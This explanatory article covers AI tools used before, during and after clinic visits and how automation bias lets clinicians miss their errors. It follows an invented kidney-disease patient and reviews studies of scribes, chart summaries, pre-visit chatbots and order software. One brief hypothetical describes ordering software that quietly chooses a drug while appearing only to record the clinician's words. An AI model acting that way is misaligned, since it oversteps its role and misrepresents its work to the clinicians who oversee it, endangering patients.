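# AI decision support before, during and after clinic visits, and the problem of automation bias

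## What does AI do around a clinic visit, and what is automation bias?

Clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) at most steps of an outpatient appointment. Before the visit, software collects the patient's concerns and summarizes the medical record for the doctor. During the visit, it drafts the note and prepares prescriptions and test orders. In the weeks afterward, it drafts messages to the patient and identifies patients who may need more care. Most of these tools run inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's notes, results, medicines and orders. Many are clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision.

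A clinician usually has to approve the software's output before it takes effect. This protects the patient only if the clinician checks the output, and people sometimes check less when they work with automation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking it and using one's own judgement.

### One patient, before and after her visit

Joan Pruitt, an invented patient, is 67 and has type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. She takes metformin for her blood sugar and lisinopril for her blood pressure. Doctors track kidney disease with the eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter. An eGFR above 90 is normal, and one below 15 means kidney failure. Joan's was 49 fourteen months ago.

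Three weeks before her diabetes check, an urgent-care clinic in another health system prescribed her naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, for a sore knee. The clinic also took blood, and after she had gone home the result showed an eGFR, a measure of kidney function, of 28. Her family doctor received the prescription details and the result in a scanned letter. Naproxen can harm weak kidneys, especially when taken with lisinopril, and the US label for metformin rules out its use below an eGFR of 30.

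A few days before the visit, a chatbot in the patient portal asks Joan what she wants to discuss. She types that her knee was bad but is much better with the new tablets. This appears on the doctor's topic list as "knee pain, improved". On the morning of the visit, the doctor opens a chart summary, an AI-written digest of her record. It draws on last year's notes, describes her kidney disease as stable with an eGFR of 49, and leaves out the scanned letter.

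During Joan's visit, an ambient scribe (an AI tool that listens and drafts the clinical note) runs on the doctor's phone. Her blood sugar has gone up. The software prepares a queued order (one that takes effect only when a clinician approves it) to double her metformin. The doctor approves it and signs a note with the words "kidney disease stable". That evening he sends her a portal message, also drafted by AI, explaining the new dose.

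Two weeks later a risk flag appears in his inbox. Risk flags are software warnings that a patient may have a condition, may develop one, or may be missing care for one. This one lists Joan as a patient whose kidneys are likely to get worse, and it suggests a repeat blood test. He closes it, as he has closed a dozen others that week.

### Rules, scores and sentences

Joan's story involves several kinds of software, which fail in different ways. The oldest kind follows a rule written by a person, such as showing a warning if a clinician orders metformin when the latest eGFR is under 30. A rule gives the same result every time, and an engineer can look up why an alert fired. It fails when its inputs are wrong or its conditions are too crude. Joan's latest eGFR of 28 is in a scanned page, while the coded results field still holds 49, so no warning appears. A similar rule may warn about a drug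 combination that is harmless for another patient.

Predictive models output a score, such as a 30% chance that a patient's kidney disease will progress within two years. Developers fit the model to past patients' records, and the clinic chooses a cut-off score above which patients are flagged. Wherever the cut-off is set, some flagged patients will stay well and some unflagged patients will get worse. A more serious failure can occur when a patient is unlike those in the training data. The model may still predict a low cancer risk with high confidence, as *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes, and a busy clinician may stop looking for alternatives.

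Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that can write summaries, answer questions and draft documents. AHRQ's *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a guide funded by a US health research agency, classes rules and scoring models as "predictive AI" and LLMs as "generative AI", which creates new text or images. Because LLMs output sentences, their errors look different from those of predictive AI. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) sorts the failures of AI scribes into fabrications (such as an examination that never took place), omissions, and misinterpretations of what the patient said.

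Some of these errors are easy to spot. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe an AI scribe in their Amsterdam cardiology clinic that wrote the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Another error is more worrying because it reads like ordinary medicine. After a patient described a history of cancer, the draft note included advice to continue chemotherapy. The two cardiologists were used to skimming junior doctors' notes before signing them, and found that habit unsafe with AI drafts.

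Nobody has a good count of how often such errors occur in daily use. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, reviewed the written feedback that doctors at a large US hospital system had left on an AI scribe. Only 467 of 50,123 visits had any. After the researchers removed comments unrelated to safety, 18.5% of the rest concerned wrong drug names, doses or instructions. But 415 of the 470 doctors had sent no feedback and one had sent 151 comments, so this percentage is a poor guide to the underlying error rate.

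In chart summaries, missing facts seem to be a bigger problem than invented ones. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected doctors' comments on 147 summaries in 2024. Doctors mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information 5 times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. The tool used a 2023 model that could take in only a few notes at once, far fewer than newer models can. That limit does not explain the transplant omission, because the assessment was recorded in a note that the tool had summarised.

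### Ergo Visit

Ergo Visit, from the Wisconsin company Epic, is the clearest real example of these steps joined in one product. Epic's EHR has 43.7% of the acute-care hospital market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). On 3 August 2026, four family and internal medicine clinicians at Ochsner Health, a health system in Louisiana, became the first to use Ergo Visit with patients. Five physicians in Epic's Garden Plot collaborative are also piloting it, and much of it combines tools that Epic already sold, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ochsner becomes 1st health system to use Epic's Ergo Visit*.

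Epic's Ergo Visit relies mainly on two AI assistants, Emmie for patients and Art for clinicians. Before the visit, Emmie collects the patient's concerns through the patient portal. Art summarises the record, and together they produce a list of possible topics. That list can include the reason for the visit and any preventive screening that is due, according to TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026). During the appointment, Art records the conversation, displays relevant parts of the chart, and drafts the note and orders. The clinician can also ask Art questions, or use Epic's database of 320 million de-identified records to see which treatments similar patients received.

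Other Epic tools are used after the visit. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a Texas health system, Art drafts plain-language messages about test results for clinicians to edit. Another tool picks out incidental findings in chest X-ray reports and can book the follow-up appointment itself, as Epic's chief medical officer explained in TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. Epic's rival Oracle sells an assistant that handles many of the same steps.

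Epic has published only a few anecdotes about the Ochsner pilot. A doctor with a last-minute appointment got a summary within seconds, with each point linked to its source note. A physician assistant spent fifteen minutes on a heart-surgery patient's incisions and diet while Art drafted the orders she had discussed. Another doctor quickly found out whether a patient with stomach pain had been tested for a particular parasite. These anecdotes are believable and show what the product is for, but they include no count of wrong summaries or orders. No evaluation of Ergo Visit as a whole appears to be public yet.

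Epic does give figures for the component tools. More than 300 organisations use its summaries, and 68% of surveyed users said that summaries which include notes from other health systems had shown them something they would otherwise have missed. Such a summary could have helped Joan's doctor. But users could not report facts that a summary left out and they never saw. For the charting tool, TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026) reports the company's early figures of about 26% less after-hours documentation and up to 60 minutes saved a day.

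There is little evidence from outside Epic, and it covers individual tools rather than the whole system. Kahl and colleagues tested an earlier Epic summary tool. Meijer and de Jong, who use Epic's scribe, saw about 30% less documentation time per visit in a first evaluation at their own clinic, which supports the general direction of Epic's claim. They also found that waiting for the draft and checking it made the gap between patients somewhat longer.

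### Automation bias and its neighbours

Joan's doctor made several mistakes, and researchers have separate names for them.

A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. The clinician made one when he approved the queued order to double his patient's metformin, even though her kidneys were too weak for the drug at any dose.

An omission error is failing to act because the system did not prompt the clinician to. He normally asks kidney patients whether they take painkillers, but he did not ask Joan when naproxen was missing from her medication list and no interaction warning appeared.

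Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and it covers information as well as recommendations. The doctor over-relied on the AI when he accepted the summary's "stable" without opening the letter. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice when it is right, as he did when he closed the kidney flag. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces the distinction to a 1997 analysis by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. The same doctor can do both in one month, and telling him to trust the software less would have helped with the metformin but not the kidney flag.

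An error made while using software is not necessarily automation bias, since doctors also forgot to ask about painkillers before software alerts existed. To show that the software contributed, researchers have to compare the same task with and without it.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 Australian medical students in their final two years. Each student prescribed for nine written cases on a simulated system, and every case included one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. Three cases had no alerts. In another three, an alert correctly identified the dangerous drug. In the last three, the system gave no warning about the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

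| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students missed the dangerous drug about half the time unaided (first column), so the faulty system accounts for only 28.7 percentage points of the 77.8% in the last column. The increase in safe drugs left out is larger and harder to attribute to other causes. The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. Students also sometimes relied on the system too little, and the 8.3% in the middle column are cases where they overrode a correct warning.

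The alerts could still be useful overall. Correct alerts cut total prescribing errors by 58.8%, while faulty ones raised them by 86.6%. On those figures, the system would have to fail in about four in ten cases before students did better without it, although this estimate counts withholding a safe drug as being as serious as prescribing a lethal one. The participants were students using a simulator with older, rule-based alerts, so the results don't establish how practising clinicians respond to newer AI.

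### How an error travels

Joan's doctor checked the summary, the order, the note and the message, but each check depended on the one before, so they were not four separate safeguards. The order was reasonable for a patient with an eGFR of 49. The note was a fair record of what he had said in the room, which was based on the summary. Comparing each draft with the previous one would never have revealed the missing letter.

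Next year's summary will then draw on a recent note, signed by her doctor, that lists her kidney disease as stable. The claim will look better supported than it did the first time, although nobody has learned anything new about her kidneys.

*AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes this path in general terms. Another clinician reads a signed note, and its text is copied into later notes, condensed into referrals, and used for billing codes and by other AI tools. A wrong dose can pass into the next medication list. The next clinician may never learn of a symptom missing from the note, and omissions are hard to catch on review because nothing on the page marks them. The article is an argument and contains no measurements. The problem is older than AI. Clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* admitted copying old text forward and forgetting to update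 it.

In an early study, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five visits between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient, and scripted 20 mistakes by the interpreter. One of the two commercial scribes tested carried 11 of these mistakes into its notes, and the other carried 12. In one scene, the clinician asked about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, and the interpreter dropped that part of the question. Both scribes recorded that the patient had no black stools, even though the patient had never heard the question. Sometimes the software did better than the interpreter, as when one scribe recovered a mention of wheezing from the original Spanish. The study used only 20 scripted errors and software from August 2025, so the exact percentages are weak evidence.

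In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) studied what carries over from a clinical note into a later AI summary. They had one LLM insert a diagnosis that the record did not support, cautiously worded as a possibility, into the records of 300 hospital admissions. A second LLM then summarised each hospital stay. The inserted diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does. The summaries nearly always still described it as only a possibility. Standard quality scores did not reflect the difference.

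A doctor on the team reviewed 24 of the cases blind and judged that 14 of the insertions were truly unsupported. Seven of the 14 had carried over into the summary, and five of those seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. So most errors of this kind don't get past the first step, at least with this model, but those that do could cause harm. Five other models carried the related diagnoses forward at rates from 5.8% to 31.2%.

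In a second experiment, the same researchers added AI-written summaries without deliberate mistakes to the records. Later summaries became slightly worse, while adding copied human text of the same length made little difference. Rewording the copied text with AI did not hurt either, which suggests that the content of the AI summaries caused the decline, not their style. The experiments used old hospital records with artificial insertions and covered only one round of reading and writing. The records of a clinic patient like Joan will go through such a round at every visit, and Liu and colleagues say the effect of repeated rounds still needs to be studied.

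An error in the record takes longer to correct than to introduce. Suppose Joan's doctor finds the letter in the spring and stops both drugs. The signed note and any referral that quoted it will still list her kidneys as stable until someone amends each document.

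## How does AI prepare clinicians for a visit, and how good is the preparation?

Software can prepare a doctor for a visit by summarising the patient's record or by having a chatbot ask the patient about symptoms and history. The summary can contain only what is in the record, and the interview depends on what the patient knows and chooses to type. Either could have caught the naproxen in Joan's case, because the prescription was in the scanned letter and the tablets were in her kitchen.

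### From record to summary

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine built so that its clinicians could use an LLM to summarise patient records and ask questions about them. The clinician picks a time range and the kinds of data to include, such as notes, lab results or records from other health systems, and the software pulls them from the EHR. Most of the data comes in one standard format, but referral records and transplant information need separate handling. When Stanford added outside records, users immediately expected scanned documents as well. A letter like Joan's can be left out at this stage, before any model processes it.

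Limiting a search by date can also leave out facts. Duke Health's Scout, a similar tool, used to offer a search of the patient's whole record. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that between May and July 2026 Duke replaced that option with a search of two years of records. The median whole-record task had cost $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day task. Scout would now miss an operation described only in a 2019 note.

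The software then has to select the model's input. ChatEHR chooses a model based on the length of the record, and splits a record that is still too long into chunks that it processes in parallel. Splitting can separate two facts that matter only together, such as a new painkiller and a falling eGFR. In Scout, an LLM plans which sources to consult, searches for relevant test results, drugs and passages, and writes from what it finds. A search about a sore knee may miss a kidney result.

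What counts as relevant also depends on the reader. Kahl and colleagues think the Epic tool they tested left out some information because it used the same fixed instructions for emergency doctors and family doctors.

When the model writes the text, it can introduce errors of meaning. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a "possible drug reaction" that becomes a "drug allergy". In a real case from Kahl and colleagues, a doctor complained that the summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve "moderate" when a cardiology note had called it "severe". Shah and colleagues found that ChatEHR's errors mostly involved the order of events, numbers such as lab values, who had done what, and the overall plan of care.

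AI summaries can also invent reasons for clinical decisions. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, an AI summary attributed an increase in diabetes medication to worsening blood sugar. According to the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood test had not happened yet. Worsening blood sugar is a common reason to raise a dose, so a reader would have little cause to doubt the summary.

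Many tools finish by linking statements to their sources. Each claim in a Scout answer has a citation that opens the source passage when clicked. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues checked 187 claims by hand and found at least some related content in the chart for all of them. But some claims relied on old notes that newer ones contradicted. Links protect against invented claims, but they don't show that a fact is current. Joan's doctor could have clicked on "eGFR 49" and found a genuine result that was fourteen months old.

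### Why missing facts are harder to find

A checker can find false statements in a summary by looking for each of its claims in the record. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR* that there is no such list to check for omissions. To find one, somebody has to review the record, decide which facts matter, and check whether the summary covers them, which is most of the work a summary is supposed to save.

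Lin and colleagues built software that helps check AI summaries by finding what they leave out. They compared clinicians' summaries of 5,000 hospital stays with the underlying notes, and trained a model to predict which sentences a clinician would include. To check a new AI summary, the software ranks the sentences in the notes by this prediction, then uses an LLM to identify which of the top 100 are missing from the summary. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents on average.

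In a test on 25 hospital stays, two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions from each AI summary. They confirmed an average of 5.6 as clinically meaningful, which is a lot for one summary. The count leaves out any omissions ranked below the top ten, but the standard was lenient, since one doctor's confirmation was enough.

The software can miss facts in two ways. It learned from what clinicians chose to write down, so it will give a low rank to facts they routinely left out. It also compares the summary only with the notes it receives, so it would have missed Joan's letter, as the summary did.

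### How often summaries are wrong

*CARE* (2026), which presents another omission detector, reports that published omission rates range from 3–4% in controlled settings to 47% in evaluations of whole visits. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted as an omission and how thoroughly they checked.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to summarise 100 real emergency visits in San Francisco and checked each section of the summaries for errors. Shah and colleagues used software to break 719 ChatEHR summaries into single claims and check each one against the record. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025) collected optional ratings from clinicians who saw Epic's summaries before outpatient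 visits at NYU Langone, a New York health system.

| Study | Summaries | False statements | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency visits | in 42% of summaries | in 47% of summaries |
| Shah and colleagues | 719 requests by clinicians | 2.3 per summary | not counted |
| Silberlust and colleagues | 444 rated outpatient summaries | in 2.9% | in 19.3% (includes "too short") |
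| Lin and colleagues | 25 hospital stays | not counted | 5.6 per summary |

The NYU clinicians reported far fewer errors than the San Francisco study found. A newer version of GPT-4 may explain some of the difference. But the NYU clinicians were preparing for appointments, and five of the 22 said they sometimes skipped the full notes because they had the summary. They will have missed some omissions, so 19.3% is probably too low. One false statement they caught was that a patient was not taking blood thinners, when the patient was. A few of the 13 reported inaccuracies were the clinician's own misreadings.

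The Stanford figure may be too high. Half of the summaries had one unsupported claim or none, and the automated checker makes mistakes. When Gao and colleagues used a similar checker on Scout, it flagged 17 claims for five patients, but a manual review found support in the chart for 11 of them. The sample is small, but the result suggests caution with error rates that come from one AI system checking another.

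Most of these errors would not have hurt anyone. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* reports that the average potential for harm in the San Francisco study was low. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger, so they should confuse fewer dates and lab values. But they still can't summarise documents they aren't given.

Doctors' own summaries are also imperfect. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which one in each pair came from AI. The AI versions were less complete but more concise, and about equally correct. The two reviewers of each pair both trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%. In the simulated primary care records, raters found 11 errors in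 the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'.

For a clinic visit, though, the usual alternative to an AI summary is a quick look through the chart. At NYU this took an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit before the tool was introduced and 3 minutes 4 seconds afterward, a difference that could be due to chance. None of these studies measured how much doctors miss when they review a chart this quickly without AI.

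### Asking the record a question

The randomized trial of Scout comes closest to that comparison. Gao and colleagues recruited 20 doctors, nurses and other staff at Duke. Each worked through ten real patient charts on a task typical of their job, such as preparing a case for a cancer meeting. They used Scout for five charts and the ordinary EHR for the other five, in random order. The average time was 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 minutes with the EHR. Senior doctors then scored the results without knowing which tool had been used for each. Work done with Scout scored 0.84 points higher out of 10 for completeness, and no worse for accuracy or relevance.

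People with an AI tool can leave out less than people without one. But the participants had instructions to verify their work, and more time than a doctor has between appointments. Duke also built the tool it was testing, and the doctors who scored the results had written the tasks. Oddly, participants thought they had done slightly worse with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel they know a patient when they look for the facts themselves, but not when they check an AI answer.

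These assistants are spreading quickly. Duke made Scout available on 8,306 clinicians' accounts in July 2026, and by early August 2,635 people had used it for 80,465 tasks. Epic's summaries run more than 16 million times a month, according to a company spokesperson quoted in Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026).

According to Oracle, clinicians can ask its Chart Review Agent plain-language questions, such as whether a patient has ever had a rash from penicillin. The answers include links to their sources. The agent can also write a pre-visit summary limited to one problem, such as a suspected urinary infection.

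Doctors in Abu Dhabi can now use an AI assistant to search Malaffi, the emirate's shared network of more than four billion medical records from different hospitals and clinics. The assistant finds test results and summarises patients' histories, according to Khaleej Times' *Four billion medical records* (2026). Doctors remain responsible for checking its answers. Its developer, M42, says it will evaluate the tool through doctors' feedback and everyday use.

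If the answer to a question like the one about penicillin is yes, the doctor can check it by clicking through to the note about the rash, but a "no" may have nothing to link to, so the doctor has to trust that the search covered everything. The false statement about blood thinners at NYU was a "no" of this kind.

### PreA: a chatbot in the waiting room

Some of what a doctor needs is not in the patient's record. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. Many patients in China see a hospital specialist without a referral, so the specialist starts with almost no information. PreA questions the patient by text or voice on a phone for about three and a half minutes. It then writes a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses, and suggested tests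 and treatments.

The trial randomly assigned patients to three groups, and the analysis covered 2,069 patients who saw 111 specialists in 24 fields. In the first group, 691 patients used PreA on their own. In the second, 689 used it with help from a medical assistant. The 689 in the third group did not use it, and their specialists received a report with only the patient's age and sex.

Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading a PreA report. Consultations then averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it, a reduction of 28.7%. Help from an assistant made no difference. Patients in the PreA-only group rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5, against 3.44 in the control group. Specialists rated the reports' value for coordinating care at 3.69 against 1.73, but this preference is unsurprising because the control reports contained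 only two facts.

The time saving is convincing because the groups were randomized and the difference is large. Participating doctors also saw more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside the trial (28.5 against 24.8), though that comparison was not randomized. It is less clear whether patients gained anything beyond a more pleasant conversation, because the trial did not measure whether they got the right diagnosis or recovered sooner. The time saving may be smaller in clinics where the doctor already has a referral letter and a long record.

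Before the trial, the researchers also trained a version of PreA on 515 recorded consultations from local clinics. With simulated patients, this version failed to give a needed diagnosis in 30% of cases and to suggest needed tests in 39%. It reproduced the shortcuts in the recordings, so the researchers used the version without this training.

### What the copying test can't show

Fifteen seconds gives a specialist little time to question a report that already names a diagnosis, so Tao and colleagues checked whether specialists were simply adopting PreA's output. They took 876 clinical notes, 576 for patients who had used PreA and 300 for patients who had not, and trained a classifier on two-thirds of them to tell the two kinds apart. On the remaining notes, the classifier did about as well as guessing, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.57. The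 numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments didn't differ significantly between the two groups either. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that doctors had not directly adopted the AI's content.

It is reasonable evidence that the specialists did not copy text. But the trial had already made copying difficult, because they read the report on the patient's phone and could not paste it into their notes. If a doctor accepted PreA's diagnosis and typed it in his own words, his note would look the same as one written by a doctor who reached that diagnosis independently.

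A bigger problem is that the test mixes right and wrong reports. If PreA correctly suggests bronchitis, a specialist who reaches the diagnosis independently and one who just accepts the suggestion will both write "bronchitis". Their notes would differ only when PreA is wrong. If 5% of the reports were wrong and the specialists followed every report, about 29 of the 576 notes would contain an error, and each would still read like an ordinary note. A classifier that compares the two groups as a whole would be very unlikely to detect this.

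PreA's diagnosis matched the specialist's note in 66.7% of cases, and the two conflicted in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases across history, diagnosis and tests. In the remaining cases, the specialist had left that part of the note blank. The low rate of conflict could mean that PreA was nearly always right, or that specialists followed it when it was wrong.

Expert reviewers scored PreA's reports well above the doctors' notes for quality. But they compared only cases where the report and the note agreed or the note was blank. This left out cases where the two disagreed, in which PreA was most likely to be wrong.

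Some evidence suggests that the reports influenced decisions. Of the 111 specialists, 72 called PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named the suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features. To learn what specialists do with a wrong suggestion, researchers would have to identify the wrong reports and compare those visits with similar ones in the control group. They could also plant errors, as Lyell and colleagues did with faulty drug alerts.

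### AMIE: asking doctors what changed

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot, at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. The researchers asked doctors whether the AI interview had affected what they did.

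AMIE's questions depended on the patient's earlier answers. It then summarised the patient's account so that the patient could correct it, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. Follow-up questions of this kind might have revealed that Joan's "new tablets" were naproxen. But AMIE had no access to medical records, so it would have missed her kidney result unless she mentioned it. The doctor received a summary and the transcript, which included the possible diagnoses.

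A physician watched every chat live through screen sharing and had to step in if there was a risk of harm to anyone, serious distress, potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient to stop. Nobody had to stop a chat. The physician added something three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

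This is encouraging, but 100 chats is a small sample. If serious problems occurred in 3% of chats, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The study also excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care, and the patients knew a doctor was watching.

For the 98 patients who attended their appointment, three doctors determined the final diagnosis from the chart eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's list. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, in 90% of cases. The diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 75% of cases and was the first in 56%. These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because no test had confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, and the reviewers then relied on the judgement of doctors who may have read AMIE's suggestions. If a wrong suggestion swayed the doctor, it would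 be counted as correct.

Doctors returned 60 surveys, and in 16 of them they had not read AMIE's output before the visit. AMIE was not connected to the EHR, so research staff had to email the transcripts. In 75% of the other 44 surveys, doctors found the output helpful for preparation, and in one a doctor called it somewhat harmful. When asked whether the output may have changed what they did during the visit, 57% answered "definitely" or "probably", 18% thought not, and the rest couldn't say or left the question blank.

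The 57% figure comes from doctors' own impressions of about 25 visits. It suggests that the output affected real care, but it doesn't show whether care got better. A doctor who asked a useful extra question because of AMIE would give the same answer as one who stopped looking for other explanations because of it. Some supervising physicians warned about relying too much on AMIE and settling on its suggestions too early.

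The study had no control group of comparable patients who saw their doctor without using AMIE first, so it can't show that visits were better, faster or safer than they would otherwise have been. It can show that the approach is workable, and 100 of the 114 patients who started a chat finished it. It can also reveal practical problems, such as the late emails, and very frequent harms.

Brodeur and colleagues compared AMIE with the doctors. Blinded reviewers rated the two sets of diagnoses about equally, and found the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. But the doctors could examine the patient, open the record and read AMIE's transcript, so the study partly compared AMIE with doctors who had its help. A trial with a randomized control group, like PreA's, and an eight-week chart review, like the Boston team's, could show whether these interviews lead to better diagnoses.

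## How does AI suggest tests, orders and treatments, and do patients fare better?

AI can handle orders in two ways. Ambient ordering software listens to the visit and writes down the orders that the clinician speaks aloud, ready to sign. Order recommendation software proposes tests or treatments itself, or warns about problems in the clinician's plan. If Joan's doctor said "let's double the metformin", ambient ordering software would have worked correctly by queuing that order, even though the order was dangerous. To warn him, software would have had to compare the order with her latest kidney result.

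### From conversation to queued order

Carbon Health's *Delivering Real-time Clinical Orders using AI* (2025) explains how the US clinic chain turns conversation into queued orders. The software first collects the reason for the visit, basic facts about the patient, the transcript so far, the lab tests available at that clinic, and any orders the clinician has already placed. In describing this step, the company doesn't mention past test results or current medicines, both of which Joan's doctor would have needed.

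A small model then checks the transcript for signs that the clinician intends to order something. Carbon Health at first ran this check as often as every ten seconds, but later slowed it to once a minute and cut the cost of running its models by 90%.

If the check finds an intent, another model writes the order. Carbon Health trained separate models for medicines, lab tests and procedures, because a single model mixed them up and produced lab tests with a dosage. The models learned from transcripts of past appointments, with each order marked at the point when the clinician placed it. They recommend no order about 20% of the time.

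The software next looks up the order in approved catalogues. It checks that the drug exists, the dose is within limits and the clinic can provide the item, and it filters out duplicates. The clinician can then add, edit or skip the order. The whole sequence takes less than eight seconds and happens three to five times per appointment.

By September 2025, more than 500 clinicians had used the tool in over 100,000 appointments. Carbon Health gives no figures for accuracy or for how often clinicians accept a suggestion, although it says it wants to raise the acceptance rate.

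The catalogue check should catch invented drugs and impossible doses, but it could easily pass Joan's order, since metformin is a real drug and double her dose may be normal. Models trained on past appointments learn what clinicians ordered, whether or not the patients needed it, much as PreA picked up shortcuts from recorded consultations.

### Incomplete orders

Doctors rarely state orders in full when they speak. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (2025) describes a research competition to extract orders from visit transcripts. In its example, a doctor clearly orders 40 milligrams a day of Lasix, a drug that removes excess fluid, but then asks for a blood sugar test in "like a month or so".

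The competition's data came from mock consultations. Medically trained annotators read each conversation and wrote down the orders as a doctor would enter them afterwards, according to *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (2025). They found 255 orders in one set of 100 conversations. *Assessing Large Language Models for Structured Medical Order Extraction* (2025) reports that their agreement with each other was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since careful readers sometimes disagree about what a doctor ordered, software will sometimes get it wrong too. About a fifth of the orders had no recorded reason.

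One solution to incomplete orders is for the software to ask the clinician for the missing details. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) requires a name, a dose, and a frequency or route for a medicine, and a type and a body part for a scan. "Some labs" and "water pill" are too vague, so the software asks the one question that would most improve the list of orders.

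Alternatively, the software could fill in the missing details itself. If the urgent-care clinician had promised Joan "something for the inflammation" and the software had queued naproxen twice a day, it would have chosen her drug while appearing only to record what the clinician said.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

The best evidence on software that comments on a clinician's plan comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus an internship and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is much weaker than current ones.

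AI Consult works in the background. When the clinical officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends GPT-4o the notes so far and a summary of relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still keep the original plan.

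WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought he had a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent him home.

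This is a success, but fever alone can raise a baby's heart rate, so clinicians who follow up similar alerts must often find a healthy heart. Only a comparison across many patients can show whether the tool helps overall, and Penda has taken part in two such comparisons.

### The 2025 study with OpenAI

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen about half of its clinicians to get AI Consult, and the study included 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The software also ran out of sight during visits with the 49, so the researchers could see which alerts would have appeared.

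A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used AI. After a first month of adjustments, visits with AI Consult had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits, and one treatment error in every 14.

Those figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Both rates are very high, and the physicians on the panel often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement was only 0.2 to 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference between groups than to create one, so it is unlikely to explain the lower error rate with the tool.

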